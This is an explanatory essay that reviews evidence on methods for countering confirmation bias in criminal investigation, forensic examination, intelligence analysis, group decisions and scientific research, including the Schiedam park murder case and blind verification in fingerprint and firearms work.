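Like warnings, it probably did less because people who check their own reasoning tend to approve of it. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study because it covers only a few states can tell herself that this is a real weakness. If she imagines the same study finding that executions deter murder, she has to ask whether she would still have objected to the number of states.

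However, the two experiments had only 150 participants in total. The consider-the-opposite message in the 2023 registered report did not significantly reduce biased assimilation, the bias studied in the first of the two experiments.

### How it might work

Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, list two suggested mechanisms for considering the opposite. It may make people less certain, or it may stop them from relying on the simulation heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily they can picture it. For example, a detective who has pictured in detail how her suspect committed the crime may overestimate how likely he is to be guilty. Picturing how he could have spent that afternoon innocently gives her an alternative to compare.

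Research on anchoring offers a related explanation. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, argue that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it. For example, someone who hears a high price for a used car may think of its new tyres and forget the rust. When the researchers asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a number they had received, the number influenced the experts' own estimates less. A favoured hypothesis may bring matching facts to mind in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

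People who argue against their own view may also just be averaging the two views. Suppose the detective thinks there is an 80% chance that her suspect is guilty. She argues the other side, which taken alone would put the chance at 40%, and settles on 60%. Most experiments would record her as less biased, even though she has not looked at any evidence more carefully. Someone who moved all her ratings towards the middle would also score better on a biased-assimilation test.

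Averaging can still be useful, especially for estimates. If a project will take 14 weeks and a manager first guesses 10, arguing against that guess might lead him to guess 17. The average, 13.5, is closer than either guess. This works when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If a detective's suspect is guilty, averaging his view with the opposing one moves him further from the truth.

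To distinguish better judgement from averaging, a trial would again need to include cases where the first view was right, because someone who only averages loses as much confidence in a correct view as in a mistaken one.

### Naming other suspects or defending the first

The legal scholar Barbara O'Brien compared two ways of getting people to question a theory. Her participants read a police file in which an obvious suspect appears early and a stronger one emerges in the second half. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an early version of the research, reports that when she asked people halfway through who the murderer was, nearly all named the obvious suspect. They still tended to suspect him after finishing the file.

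In *Prime suspect* (2009), O'Brien asked some of the people who had named a suspect to explain how he could be innocent. They showed less bias on several measures, and ended up much like people who had never named a suspect. Others, who had to name two more suspects, were as biased as people who had named only one. The paper is one of the main sources for the idea that people need to attack their own theory as well as think of alternatives.

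Averaging alone doesn't easily explain the result, since two more suspects should also have drawn some suspicion away from the first. Perhaps explaining how a suspect might be innocent requires people to reconsider how strong the evidence against him is, while they can add names to a list without going back to it.

In another experiment, reported in *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation*, Rassin (2010) told some police officers, district attorneys and judges about an alternative suspect. This did not change how incriminating they found the evidence against the main suspect, but university students did take the alternative into account.

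O'Brien (2009), in *A Recipe for Bias*, also studied what happens when people expect to argue for their theory. She was interested in prosecutors, who must persuade a jury but also have a duty to see justice done. In two experiments with a total of 214 people, she told participants she would judge them on different things, then had them read a homicide file and choose three lines of investigation. The table shows how many of the three, on average, focused on the prime suspect.

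| Participants expected O'Brien to judge them on | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| The outcome of their decision | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| How they reached their decision | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| How well they could persuade others of the suspect's guilt | 1.54 | 1.63 |

In the first experiment, those who expected to persuade others also read ambiguous evidence as more incriminating. In the second, they remembered the file as pointing more strongly towards guilt.

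Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning would predict this result, but the result also raises a problem for consider-the-opposite. If preparing a case for guilt makes people more inclined to think a suspect guilty, preparing a case for innocence might make them more inclined to think the suspect innocent, whether or not the suspect did it. An experiment in which the suspect is always innocent can't detect that effect.

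### Scoring the evidence twice

Rassin designed a pen-and-paper tool that makes people check each piece of evidence against an alternative theory. In Rassin (2018), *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool*, participants read a criminal case and formed an impression of the suspect's guilt. Some also read a scenario in which he was innocent, and others read that scenario and then scored how well each piece of evidence fitted guilt and how well it fitted innocence. Rassin found that scoring helped reduce tunnel vision, the police term for fixing on one suspect.

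Suppose a witness saw the suspect running from a shop that had just been robbed. Someone who thinks he is guilty will give the sighting the highest score for how well it fits his guilt. The tool then has them score how well it fits a scenario in which he was running for a bus, and that score may be almost as high. They can then see that the sighting does little to show which scenario is true.

Niccolson and Rassin, in *The effect of confession evidence on conviction*, tested alternative scenarios as a remedy for confirmation bias with 230 Dutch police officers and did not replicate the earlier benefit. Their case centered on a confession, which may be harder to explain away than other evidence.

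The Norwegian researchers Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023) had more success with a simple instruction. In *Have you considered the opposite?*, they instructed about half of 100 officers to consider the opposite and gave the rest no further instructions. They describe the effect as promising. But they measured the alternative hypotheses that officers wrote down, which is close to what the instruction asked for, and O'Brien's participants named alternatives without becoming less biased.

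### The Schiedam park murder

In June 2000, someone attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, in the Netherlands. One child died, and the other survived by pretending to be dead. The police soon focused on Kees B., a man with a history of paedophilic behaviour who had approached another boy in the same park. He confessed, and a court convicted him even though the surviving child's description did not fit him and a tachograph, which records a vehicle's movements, showed that he could not have reached the park in time. Years later another man confessed, and DNA evidence confirmed that man's guilt.

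The case led to changes in Dutch policing, including the Scenario Reconstruction Method. Investigators who use it start by asking "What happened?" instead of "Who did it?", and use the evidence to reconstruct several possible sequences of events. They then try to refute each one by looking for evidence that fits some sequences but not others.

Sarah Lenz, Eric Rassin and two colleagues tested these two ideas separately in *What happened and what proves you wrong*, with 293 current and future German police officers who had an average age of 25 and three years' experience. The officers read a version of the Schiedam case that presented Kees B. (under another name) and the surviving 12-year-old boy as suspects.

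The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups in a two-by-two design. Half had to name the probable culprit and list the evidence against that person, and the other half had to describe two possible versions of what had happened. All of them then received new evidence. The crime had taken place between 17:15 and 17:34, and given when Kees B. left work, he could not have arrived before 17:27. That left him seven minutes at most to find the children, commit the crime and flee. Half of the officers given each task listed ways this evidence supported their earlier answer, and the other half listed ways it contradicted it.

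Finally, each officer proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated Kees B.'s guilt from 0 to 100. Lower ratings were more accurate because he was innocent.

| Average rating of Kees B.'s guilt | Listed support for their answer | Listed contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asked who did it | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Asked what happened | 44.3 | 44.7 |

Neither instruction helped. Average ratings differed by less than three points between groups and were highest among officers who received both instructions. Lenz and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which can give evidence that an effect is absent. The ratings were about six times as likely under a model with no effect as under one in which the question (who did it or what happened) made a difference. Members of the criminal investigation office, who would normally handle such a case, rated the innocent man about nine points higher than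 other officers did.

The instructions did change the next steps that officers proposed. Officers who had described what happened proposed more steps that examined evidence about the event and fewer that focused on a particular suspect. Officers who had listed contradictions proposed more steps that could prove an assumption wrong, such as asking Kees B.'s colleagues whether he had left straight after clocking out. Each instruction also improved the steps in the way the other was meant to. Lenz and colleagues argue from this that the officers were not just repeating what they had read. However, one coder scored every step on both scales, and a step that gathers evidence may also look more like a test of an assumption.

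This positive result has weaker support than the finding about guilt. A second coder checked a fifth of the answers and agreed with the first on only 51% of the ratings of suspect or evidence focus, and 56% of the ratings of whether a step tested an assumption. When Lenz and colleagues kept only the 237 officers who had followed both instructions, most of the effects on next steps shrank and were no longer credible. If the instructions had caused the effects, one would expect them to be larger among these officers, although dropping people also makes the groups smaller and less comparable.

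The experiment may also have produced too little bias to correct. Lenz and colleagues did not ask everyone at the start whom they suspected, because they wanted half the officers not to think about suspects. Among the 159 whose answers clearly named a suspect, more chose the boy than Kees B. In a pilot with 36 people, the average guilt rating was 51 for Kees B. and 41 for an unknown person, a difference that was not reliable. An instruction to question one's theory can hardly improve the judgement of someone who has not settled on the wrong theory. The result therefore applies less to detectives who, like those in Schiedam, are already convinced.

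### Do better next steps matter if the verdict stays the same?

Lenz and colleagues never told officers what their proposed steps would have uncovered, so the findings could not affect the ratings as they would in a real investigation. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 44% chance that Kees B. is guilty, and asks Kees B.'s colleagues whether he left straight after work. If he is guilty, he must have left at once. If he is innocent, suppose there is an even chance that he stayed to talk. There is then a 28% chance (half of 56%) that the colleagues will say he stayed, which would clear him. If they say he left at once, the officer's estimate of his guilt should rise to about 61%. Thinking harder about the same file can't produce a change like either of these.

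The investigative steps that police choose also largely determine what evidence prosecutors and judges see, so a one-sided search can mislead even a fair judge. *Let's find the evidence* (2010) treated a preference for follow-up investigations that would confirm guilt as a sign of confirmation bias in itself.

But new evidence helps only if people weigh it properly, and failing to do so was part of what went wrong in the Schiedam case. The description and the tachograph data both pointed away from Kees B., but the court still convicted him. The officers in the experiment also learned that he had seven minutes at most, but still rated his guilt at over 40 on average.

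Other studies have also found effects on how people handle evidence but not on what they conclude. In an experiment that Lenz and colleagues describe, Enide Maegherman and her colleagues asked participants to decide whether a murder defendant was guilty. Some had to justify their decision, some to explain how they had reached it, and some to try to refute it. The groups did not differ in how guilty they thought the defendant was. However, those who explained or tried to refute their decision gave more consideration to evidence in his favour, and participants who gave it more consideration were more likely to acquit. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted his guilt may have paid more attention to that evidence.

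The best sign that better reasoning can change behaviour comes from *A Cognitive View of Policing*, a much larger trial that randomly assigned training among 2,070 Chicago officers. In laboratory tests, trained officers considered more evidence and thought of more explanations for what people were doing. On duty, they used force less and made fewer discretionary arrests, while their overall activity stayed the same. However, the trial tested a training programme rather than a sentence in a questionnaire, and it concerned street encounters, where an officer's reading of a situation leads directly to action, rather than cases that several people build over months.

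### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method for the same purpose, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer described in a 1999 book published by the CIA. Analysts put every plausible hypothesis and all the relevant evidence in a table. They mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, set aside evidence that fits all of them equally well, and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They then check how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and list future events that would show it to be wrong.

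Here is a small matrix for the Schiedam case.

| Evidence | Kees B. did it | A stranger did it |
|---|---|---|
| He had approached a boy in the same park | Consistent | Consistent |
| He went to the park around that time | Consistent | Consistent |
| He confessed | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The surviving child's description did not fit him | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| He could not have arrived in time | Inconsistent | Consistent |
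| **Items against** | **2** | **1** |

An investigator who looked only for evidence of Kees B.'s guilt would find three items, two of which made him look very suspicious. These two drop out of the matrix because they would be just as true if a stranger had committed the murder. Of the three items left, two count against his guilt.

The matrix also shows how much ACH depends on the analyst's judgment. Someone who thinks that innocent people never confess might count the confession double, which would make the score two against two. Someone who considers a confession made under pressure nearly worthless might remove it. The last row should probably settle the matter by itself, since a man who was elsewhere cannot have done it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that the method has no clear criteria for choosing hypotheses,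 marking evidence as inconsistent or judging how well it tells hypotheses apart.

ACH also doesn't account for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before looking at the evidence. Dhami and colleagues tested ACH with a problem where base rates matter. They asked 50 intelligence analysts in the UK, with an average of 14 months' experience, to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had 12 clues, such as the language the man spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe.

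Combining the clues with the population shares gives the following answer.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Chance that the man belongs to it | Chance divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how well the clues alone fit each tribe. The clues fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda. The man is far more likely to be a Conda only because there are six times as many Conda, and an analyst who counts clues cannot take that into account.

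The researchers randomly assigned half the analysts to a half-day of ACH training before the task. The rest had no ACH training and could work as they liked.

| | ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Took all 12 clues into account | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which clues best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
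| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts were more thorough but no more accurate, and about two-thirds of each group chose the wrong tribe. Training seems to have drawn attention away from the population shares. Only five trained analysts followed the rule meant to counter confirmation bias, which was to judge the tribes solely by the evidence against them, while 19 used evidence on both sides. Many of the untrained analysts already worked in a similar way, and 16 of the 25 drew a matrix unprompted.

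The task gave analysts no reason to favour one tribe, so it was a weak test of whether ACH helps someone who already believes a hypothesis. Earlier trials gave people an initial belief by presenting evidence in stages, with the early evidence favouring one hypothesis. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and his colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience of analysis but not among those with it, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. ACH did not make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses. In another trial that year, with nine groups of three, groups whose members started with similar beliefs were more biased than those whose members disagreed. All nine groups used ACH, so the trial didn't test whether the method helped.

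*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) examined whether ACH affects how people search for evidence. The researchers taught some of 191 law students about ACH and gave the others general information about biases. The students read about a case with a main suspect and chose six questions from a list of 24, half of which would bring out incriminating information and half information in the suspect's favour. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to reduce. Like Dhami's analysts, the students taught about ACH failed to apply it properly.

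These trials give little reason to expect that ACH makes conclusions more accurate, although intelligence agencies and defence ministries recommend it in their handbooks. The matrix may still help analysts show colleagues how they reached a conclusion, so that colleagues can dispute particular cells.

### Practice over a longer period

Lenz and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too brief to change a settled way of thinking. Their officers had a few minutes with each instruction, while Dhami's analysts had half a day with theirs. Students have more time to make a habit of arguing against their own views.

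Hane's *A Classroom Intervention to Reduce Confirmation Bias* describes an exercise that biology and philosophy teachers designed together, in which students deliberately practised checking their own thinking. The teachers compared these students' later presentations with those of students who had not done the exercise. The trained students cited more reliable sources (p = 0.009) and more sources from the opposing side, and gave more reasons against their own ideas (p = 0.003).

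Unlike the police instructions, the exercise affected work that students had to research for themselves. But that work still measures how they search for evidence, as next steps did in the Schiedam experiment, and students may judge the opposing sources they cite harshly. The teachers could check this with a version of the death-penalty experiment, having students mark two papers that use the same methods, one supporting their conclusion and one contradicting it.

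## Procedures that control what people see and who checks them

The remedies described so far ask people to notice or resist a bias, but a procedure can sometimes make that unnecessary. A confession can't sway a fingerprint examiner who never hears about it, and an examiner checking a colleague's work can't defer to a conclusion she hasn't seen. Forensic laboratories, the Dutch police and scientific journals have all adopted procedures based on this idea. Most of the evidence comes from observing these procedures in use, often without a comparison group, so it is clearer that they change what people do than that they make conclusions more accurate.

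### What context does to forensic examiners

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, who spent two weeks in jail. The examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. After finding some real similarities, they began to see details in the blurred print that were clear only in his. The colleague who checked the match already knew their conclusion. The US Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the FBI have some matches checked by examiners who did not know the first result.

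Itiel Dror and David Charlton showed in 2006 that context could change a fingerprint examiner's judgement. They gave examiners prints that the same people had judged years earlier in real cases, and added context to some of them, such as a suspect's confession. The examiners changed 17% of their judgements on the prints with added context, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Examiners sometimes change their judgements without added context, so the context may not explain all of these changes.

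The 2025 facial recognition paper also reports a new experiment in which participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. In one task, one of the three had supposedly committed similar crimes before. In the other, each face came with a score for how closely the software had supposedly matched it to the perpetrator's. The researchers assigned the criminal histories and scores at random, but participants thought the person with the matching history or the high score looked more like the perpetrator. All the candidates were innocent, yet 57% of participants picked one in the criminal-history task and 74% in the software task. Some would have done so without the extra information, so which candidate participants chose is better evidence of bias than how many chose one.

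Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko's 2019 review, which *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites, covered 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced examiners in 9 of the 11 studies that tested for this, and knowing a previous examiner's decision influenced them in all four studies that tested for that. But many studies in this field are small, and some have no control group or don't measure whether examiners' answers were right.

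### The evidence first, the suspect second

The simplest protection is a case manager who knows everything about a case but gives each analyst only what the analysis requires (*How Much Information is Too Much?*, 2019, from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics). A case manager can hold back a confession but not the suspect's fingerprint, because the examiner has to compare that print with the one from the crime scene. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, therefore proposed controlling the order in which examiners see information, a method they called linear sequential unmasking.

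1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features and records how confident she is.
2. Only then does she see the suspect's print and compare the two.
3. She may revise her first analysis, but only within set limits, and she documents every change.

An earlier version, from 2008, allowed unlimited changes if the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that documenting a biased change makes it visible without preventing it. They suggested that laboratories could cap the number of changes, let examiners add features but never delete any, or set limits based on the examiner's confidence in each feature. Suppose an examiner marked six features with confidence and three doubtfully, and wants to drop two after seeing the suspect's print. She could drop a doubtful one with an explanation. To drop a confident one, she would need a review by a colleague who hadn't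 seen her work, or the rules might forbid it.

Too strict a limit would do harm, because the suspect's print sometimes helps an examiner notice a feature they had missed. In a 2015 study for the FBI, Bradford Ulery and his colleagues had 170 examiners mark up prints before and after seeing the print for comparison. In 90% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features after seeing the second print. In the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features at that stage. Large revisions may be a useful warning sign, but one false match isn't enough evidence for a laboratory to decide where to set the limit.

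Later work extended the method to other kinds of evidence, proposing that experts start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a pathologist should examine the body before learning anything else about the death. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same rule to detectives, who should watch camera footage before reading what witnesses said. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* offers laboratories a worksheet for ordering evidence this way, since they had received little concrete guidance.

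Some researchers argue that context makes examiners more accurate, so withholding it does more harm than good. The Open University's *CSI* describes a case in which examiners who lacked context missed blood samples that turned out to be crucial. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a statistical model by William Thompson, one of Dror's co-authors, in which the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply if irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker similarity as a match.

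Withholding context can also keep jurors from counting the same evidence twice, which is a reason to do it even if context makes examiners more accurate. Suppose a juror starts by thinking guilt and innocence equally likely. She hears of a confession that is four times as likely from a guilty person as from an innocent one, and of a fingerprint match that is ten times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds of guilt are 40 to 1, or about 98%. But if the examiner knew about the confession and would have declared a match because of it, the match adds nothing and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Nobody in the courtroom may realise that the juror has counted the confession twice.

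The experiments on context show why the order of work could matter, but they did not test whether laboratories that adopt linear sequential unmasking make fewer mistakes. The FBI moved towards a more linear approach partly because of the Mayfield case. A fall in known errors since then would be weak evidence that this approach works, because courts and laboratories discover few errors and the FBI changed its standards and documentation at the same time.

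### A second examiner who doesn't know the answer

Many laboratories have a second examiner check important conclusions. She can usually see the first examiner's notes and conclusion, so it is hard to know whether she agrees because of the evidence or because she knows what her colleague decided. In blind verification she sees neither. *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes how the US Army's crime laboratory checked all its fingerprint comparisons this way for six months. The second examiner received only the crime-scene print and the known prints the first examiner had compared with it. The laboratory did not tell her whose the known prints were or whether they came from a database search, but she could ask about the surface the crime-scene print was on. The two examiners then compared conclusions and settled any differences under the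 laboratory's usual rules.

The laboratory wanted to know how often examiners disagreed and how much time the checks took. Neither figure can show which examiner was right, because in a real case nobody knows for certain who left the print.

Erwin Mattijssen and his colleagues had the same problem when they studied real firearms cases in Europe, but they could compare blind checks with open ones. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, the two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of conclusions when the check was blind and in 12.5% when it was open, so the odds of disagreement were about five times as high with blind checks. The odds that an examiner's conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status ones.

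The study shows that blind checks are more independent, but it can't show how many errors they catch. Examiners in open checks seem to go along with a verdict they have already seen, especially a senior colleague's, but some of their agreement could be legitimate. The first examiner's notes may point out a mark that the second would have missed, and senior examiners may prevail because they are better. Some disagreements about strength are also minor, such as whether the evidence supports a match strongly or very strongly.

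Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, say that only one empirical study has examined verification in firearms work. They want laboratories to abandon open checks, in which the checker knows the first examiner's conclusion. They describe a 2023 test in which examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun that had fired none of the four. On the three difficult bullets, examiners declared a false match 19.2% of the time. Some later said they had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One examiner had a colleague who knew his conclusion check it, and the colleague agreed without discussion. Expectation can't explain all the errors, because the three bullets were also hard to judge, and nearly half of the answers on them were "inconclusive".

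Real cases can create the same expectation. On some forms, the laboratory is asked to "match these bullets to this gun", and examiners are told that leads from a US database that suggests links between shootings must be confirmed. In a recent Rhode Island case, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American reports that open checking made the mistake worse.

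OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, already recommends blind checks of fingerprints in several circumstances, but its *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) acknowledges that OSAC has no data to support this. It is unclear whether blind checks are more accurate than open ones, and they cost more. Even if they are no more accurate, a court could give more weight to two examiners who agreed without consulting each other.

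The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases, whose answers it knows, into its examiners' normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 570 determinations in 51 such cases. None was unsatisfactory, although examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. So far the system has tested examiners, not checking procedures. But a laboratory could use it to compare the accuracy of blind and open checks by randomly assigning half of its mock cases to each, then counting how many errors each kind caught and how many correct conclusions each overturned.

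Another procedure, the filler-control method, is modelled on police line-ups. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's and with several prints from people known to be innocent, without knowing which is the suspect's. With five of these fillers, a random guess would fall on the suspect only one time in six, and a match to a filler would be a known error. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, people acting as fingerprint examiners wrongly matched far fewer innocent suspects under this method than under the standard one. The paper rates neither method as better overall, because an examiner's decision not to pick the suspect was weaker evidence of innocence under the filler-control method. Pena, in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*, found that experts beat novices on fingerprints but not on shoeprints, so results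 from people acting as examiners may not carry over to professionals.

Examiners also have to accept these procedures. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a survey of 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries, found that most saw bias as a problem in their field but few thought it affected them. Fewer than half supported blind testing, and many believed that willpower was enough to prevent bias. A blind check works even if examiners think they don't need it, but a laboratory may never introduce one if most of its examiners think that way.

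### An outsider in the investigation

Detectives can't work without a theory of the case, so the Dutch police tried having someone else challenge it. After the wrongful conviction in the Schiedam park murder, an official evaluation by Posthumus (2005) led to better oversight of investigations and, in 2006, to a procedure called *Tegenspraak*, roughly "contradiction". An investigator from outside the team asks whether the evidence supports the team's theories and decisions, whether the team has found and pursued other lines of inquiry, and whether it had good reasons for ruling out other theories.

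Salet and Terpstra (2013), in *Tegenspraak bij de politie*, studied 26 of these reviews and interviewed members of the police forces involved. The reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. Reviewers struggled over how closely to work with the team, because they needed to know the case well enough to challenge it convincingly but risked coming to share the team's theory. Salet and Terpstra recommended continuing the reviews despite their modest effects and the scarce police time they took up.

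According to *What happened and what proves you wrong*, the evaluation also found that reviews could make a team more reflective and critical, but the effects were subtle and depended heavily on how open the team leader was to criticism. The leader decides whether to follow the outsider's advice. Leaders who are already sure of their suspect most need the challenge but are probably the least likely to act on it.

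Because there were no similar teams without a reviewer for comparison, the researchers could not tell what effect the reviews had. A team that changed direction after a review might have done so anyway when new evidence arrived. Open-minded leaders may also run better investigations even without a reviewer, which would make the reviews look more useful in their teams. And since the researchers did not know who had committed each crime, some changes of direction might have been for the worse. The police could learn more by randomly choosing which eligible cases get a reviewer and comparing how many alternative suspects and scenarios the teams had investigated a month later.

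### Pretending to disagree

A *Tegenspraak* reviewer is assigned to find fault but may privately think the team is right, and experiments suggest that this matters. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) asked 201 employees and managers which of two options they preferred, then put them into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate, who argued against the group's favourite. The groups then chose further information to read. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from choosing mainly information that supported their favourite, partly because it made them less confident.

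In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported similar results for what people think. A person who sincerely held a minority view prompted others to produce more original ideas than someone playing the role did. Contrary to the intended effect, people who listened to the role-player sometimes thought of more reasons for their initial view, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side and could stop worrying about it. This is consistent with Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason best against opponents who sincerely disagree.

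A devil's advocate can still be better than having no critic. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, student groups that built formal criticism into their discussion of a business case made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with how they worked together, which may be one reason organisations rarely keep up the practice.

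To find people who already disagree, an organisation could do what Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues did and ask people for their preferences separately, before any discussion, then make sure that the group includes someone from each side. This fails when everybody prefers the same option, which is when an assigned critic or an outsider seems most useful.

### Hiding results from scientists

Journals accept registered reports before the results are known, so if journals favour studies that support their hypotheses, such studies should be rarer among registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

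Part of the gap could come from the choice of hypotheses. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted the original. But even among the others, only about half of the hypotheses were supported. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a disappointing result, since it guarantees publication.

This can't explain everything. Suppose a share *t* of the hypotheses that psychologists test is true, and that their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly find a false one 5% of the time. The share of positive results is then 0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*). It equals 44% if about half of the hypotheses are true (*t* = 0.52), which is plausible, but it can't exceed 80% even if all of them are. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses and almost never miss an effect.

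So disappointing results are missing from ordinary papers, but confirmation bias is only one possible reason. Journals may reject them, researchers may never write them up, or researchers may try several analyses until one gives the result they want. Only the last clearly involves treating evidence one-sidedly, and the comparison can't separate it from the other two. Because studies weren't randomly assigned to formats, the comparison also can't show how much of the gap registration caused.

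Blind analysis addresses the researcher's own bias more directly. Richard Feynman described how, after Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge slightly too low, later measurements crept up towards the right value instead of jumping to it. Feynman said that physicists whose results were far above Millikan's looked for mistakes until they found some, while those whose results were close to his did not look as hard.

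To prevent this, a computer can add a secret number to the result. Suppose the data give 5.0 and the secret number is 3.2, so the team sees 8.2. They can still look for faulty instruments and decide which readings to discard, but they can't tell whether a decision moves the answer towards the one they expected. When they agree that the analysis is finished, they subtract the secret number and publish whatever is left. Frank Dunnington did something similar in the 1930s, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He had his machinist build the apparatus so that Dunnington knew one crucial angle only roughly, and he didn't measure it exactly until the end.

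In psychology, Alexandra Sarafoglou and her colleagues (2023) gave 120 teams the same data on religion and well-being. They randomly assigned teams either to write a detailed plan in advance or to develop their analysis on a scrambled version of the data before receiving the real one. The teams with scrambled data departed from their intended analysis less often and spent about as much time as the others. Scrambled data let analysts deal with surprises, such as an oddly distributed variable, that they may not foresee when writing a plan in advance. The study measured how closely teams kept to their intended analysis, so it doesn't show that blind analysis gives more accurate answers.

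### Choosing between training and procedure

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments and found none that directly compared training people with changing how they work. Of the 100, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, 62 tested changes to the options or information that people face, such as making the best option the default, and six combined both approaches.

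The two sets of experiments also differ in size and setting, which makes an indirect comparison unreliable. Experiments that tried to change people averaged 232 participants and mostly took place in laboratories. Those that changed the decision averaged 2,254 participants, and more than a third took place in the field. Only two of the 100 experiments studied groups, even though groups make many of the decisions that matter most to organisations.

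Fasolo and colleagues propose some rules for choosing. They inferred these rules from the kinds of decision that researchers had studied, and present them as predictions to test.

| Question | Training suits | Changing the decision suits |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the best option yet? | No | Yes, and the aim is to get people to choose it |
| What is the decision like? | New, uncertain, complicated | Routine, stable, simple |
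| Do staff have time to learn? | Yes | No |
| Do staff stay for long? | Yes, so they keep using what they learned | No |
| Do staff share the organisation's goals and trust it? | Not necessarily | Yes |

In a 2015 experiment, people with a large bias blind spot benefited less from training on attribution error. Fasolo and colleagues suggest that changing how the decision is set up may work better for such people, but the experiment didn't test this.

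Blind checks and unmasking don't fit well with Fasolo and colleagues' definition of changing the decision, which is steering people towards an option that somebody has already identified as better. A fingerprint laboratory doesn't know whose print it has, so it can't steer examiners towards the right answer. It controls what they see so that their answer depends on the evidence. Soll, Milkman and Payne write about changing the task instead of the person, and their broader definition leaves room for these procedures.

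Under the rules in the table, software architects should get training, because they make complicated decisions with no agreed answer. But a company could also follow the same order of work as the fingerprint laboratory. Someone from another team would read the requirements for a system and write down the designs she would consider, with her confidence in each, before she saw what the architects had chosen. She wouldn't need to know the right answer. If her list differed from theirs, the company would have found someone who really disagreed.
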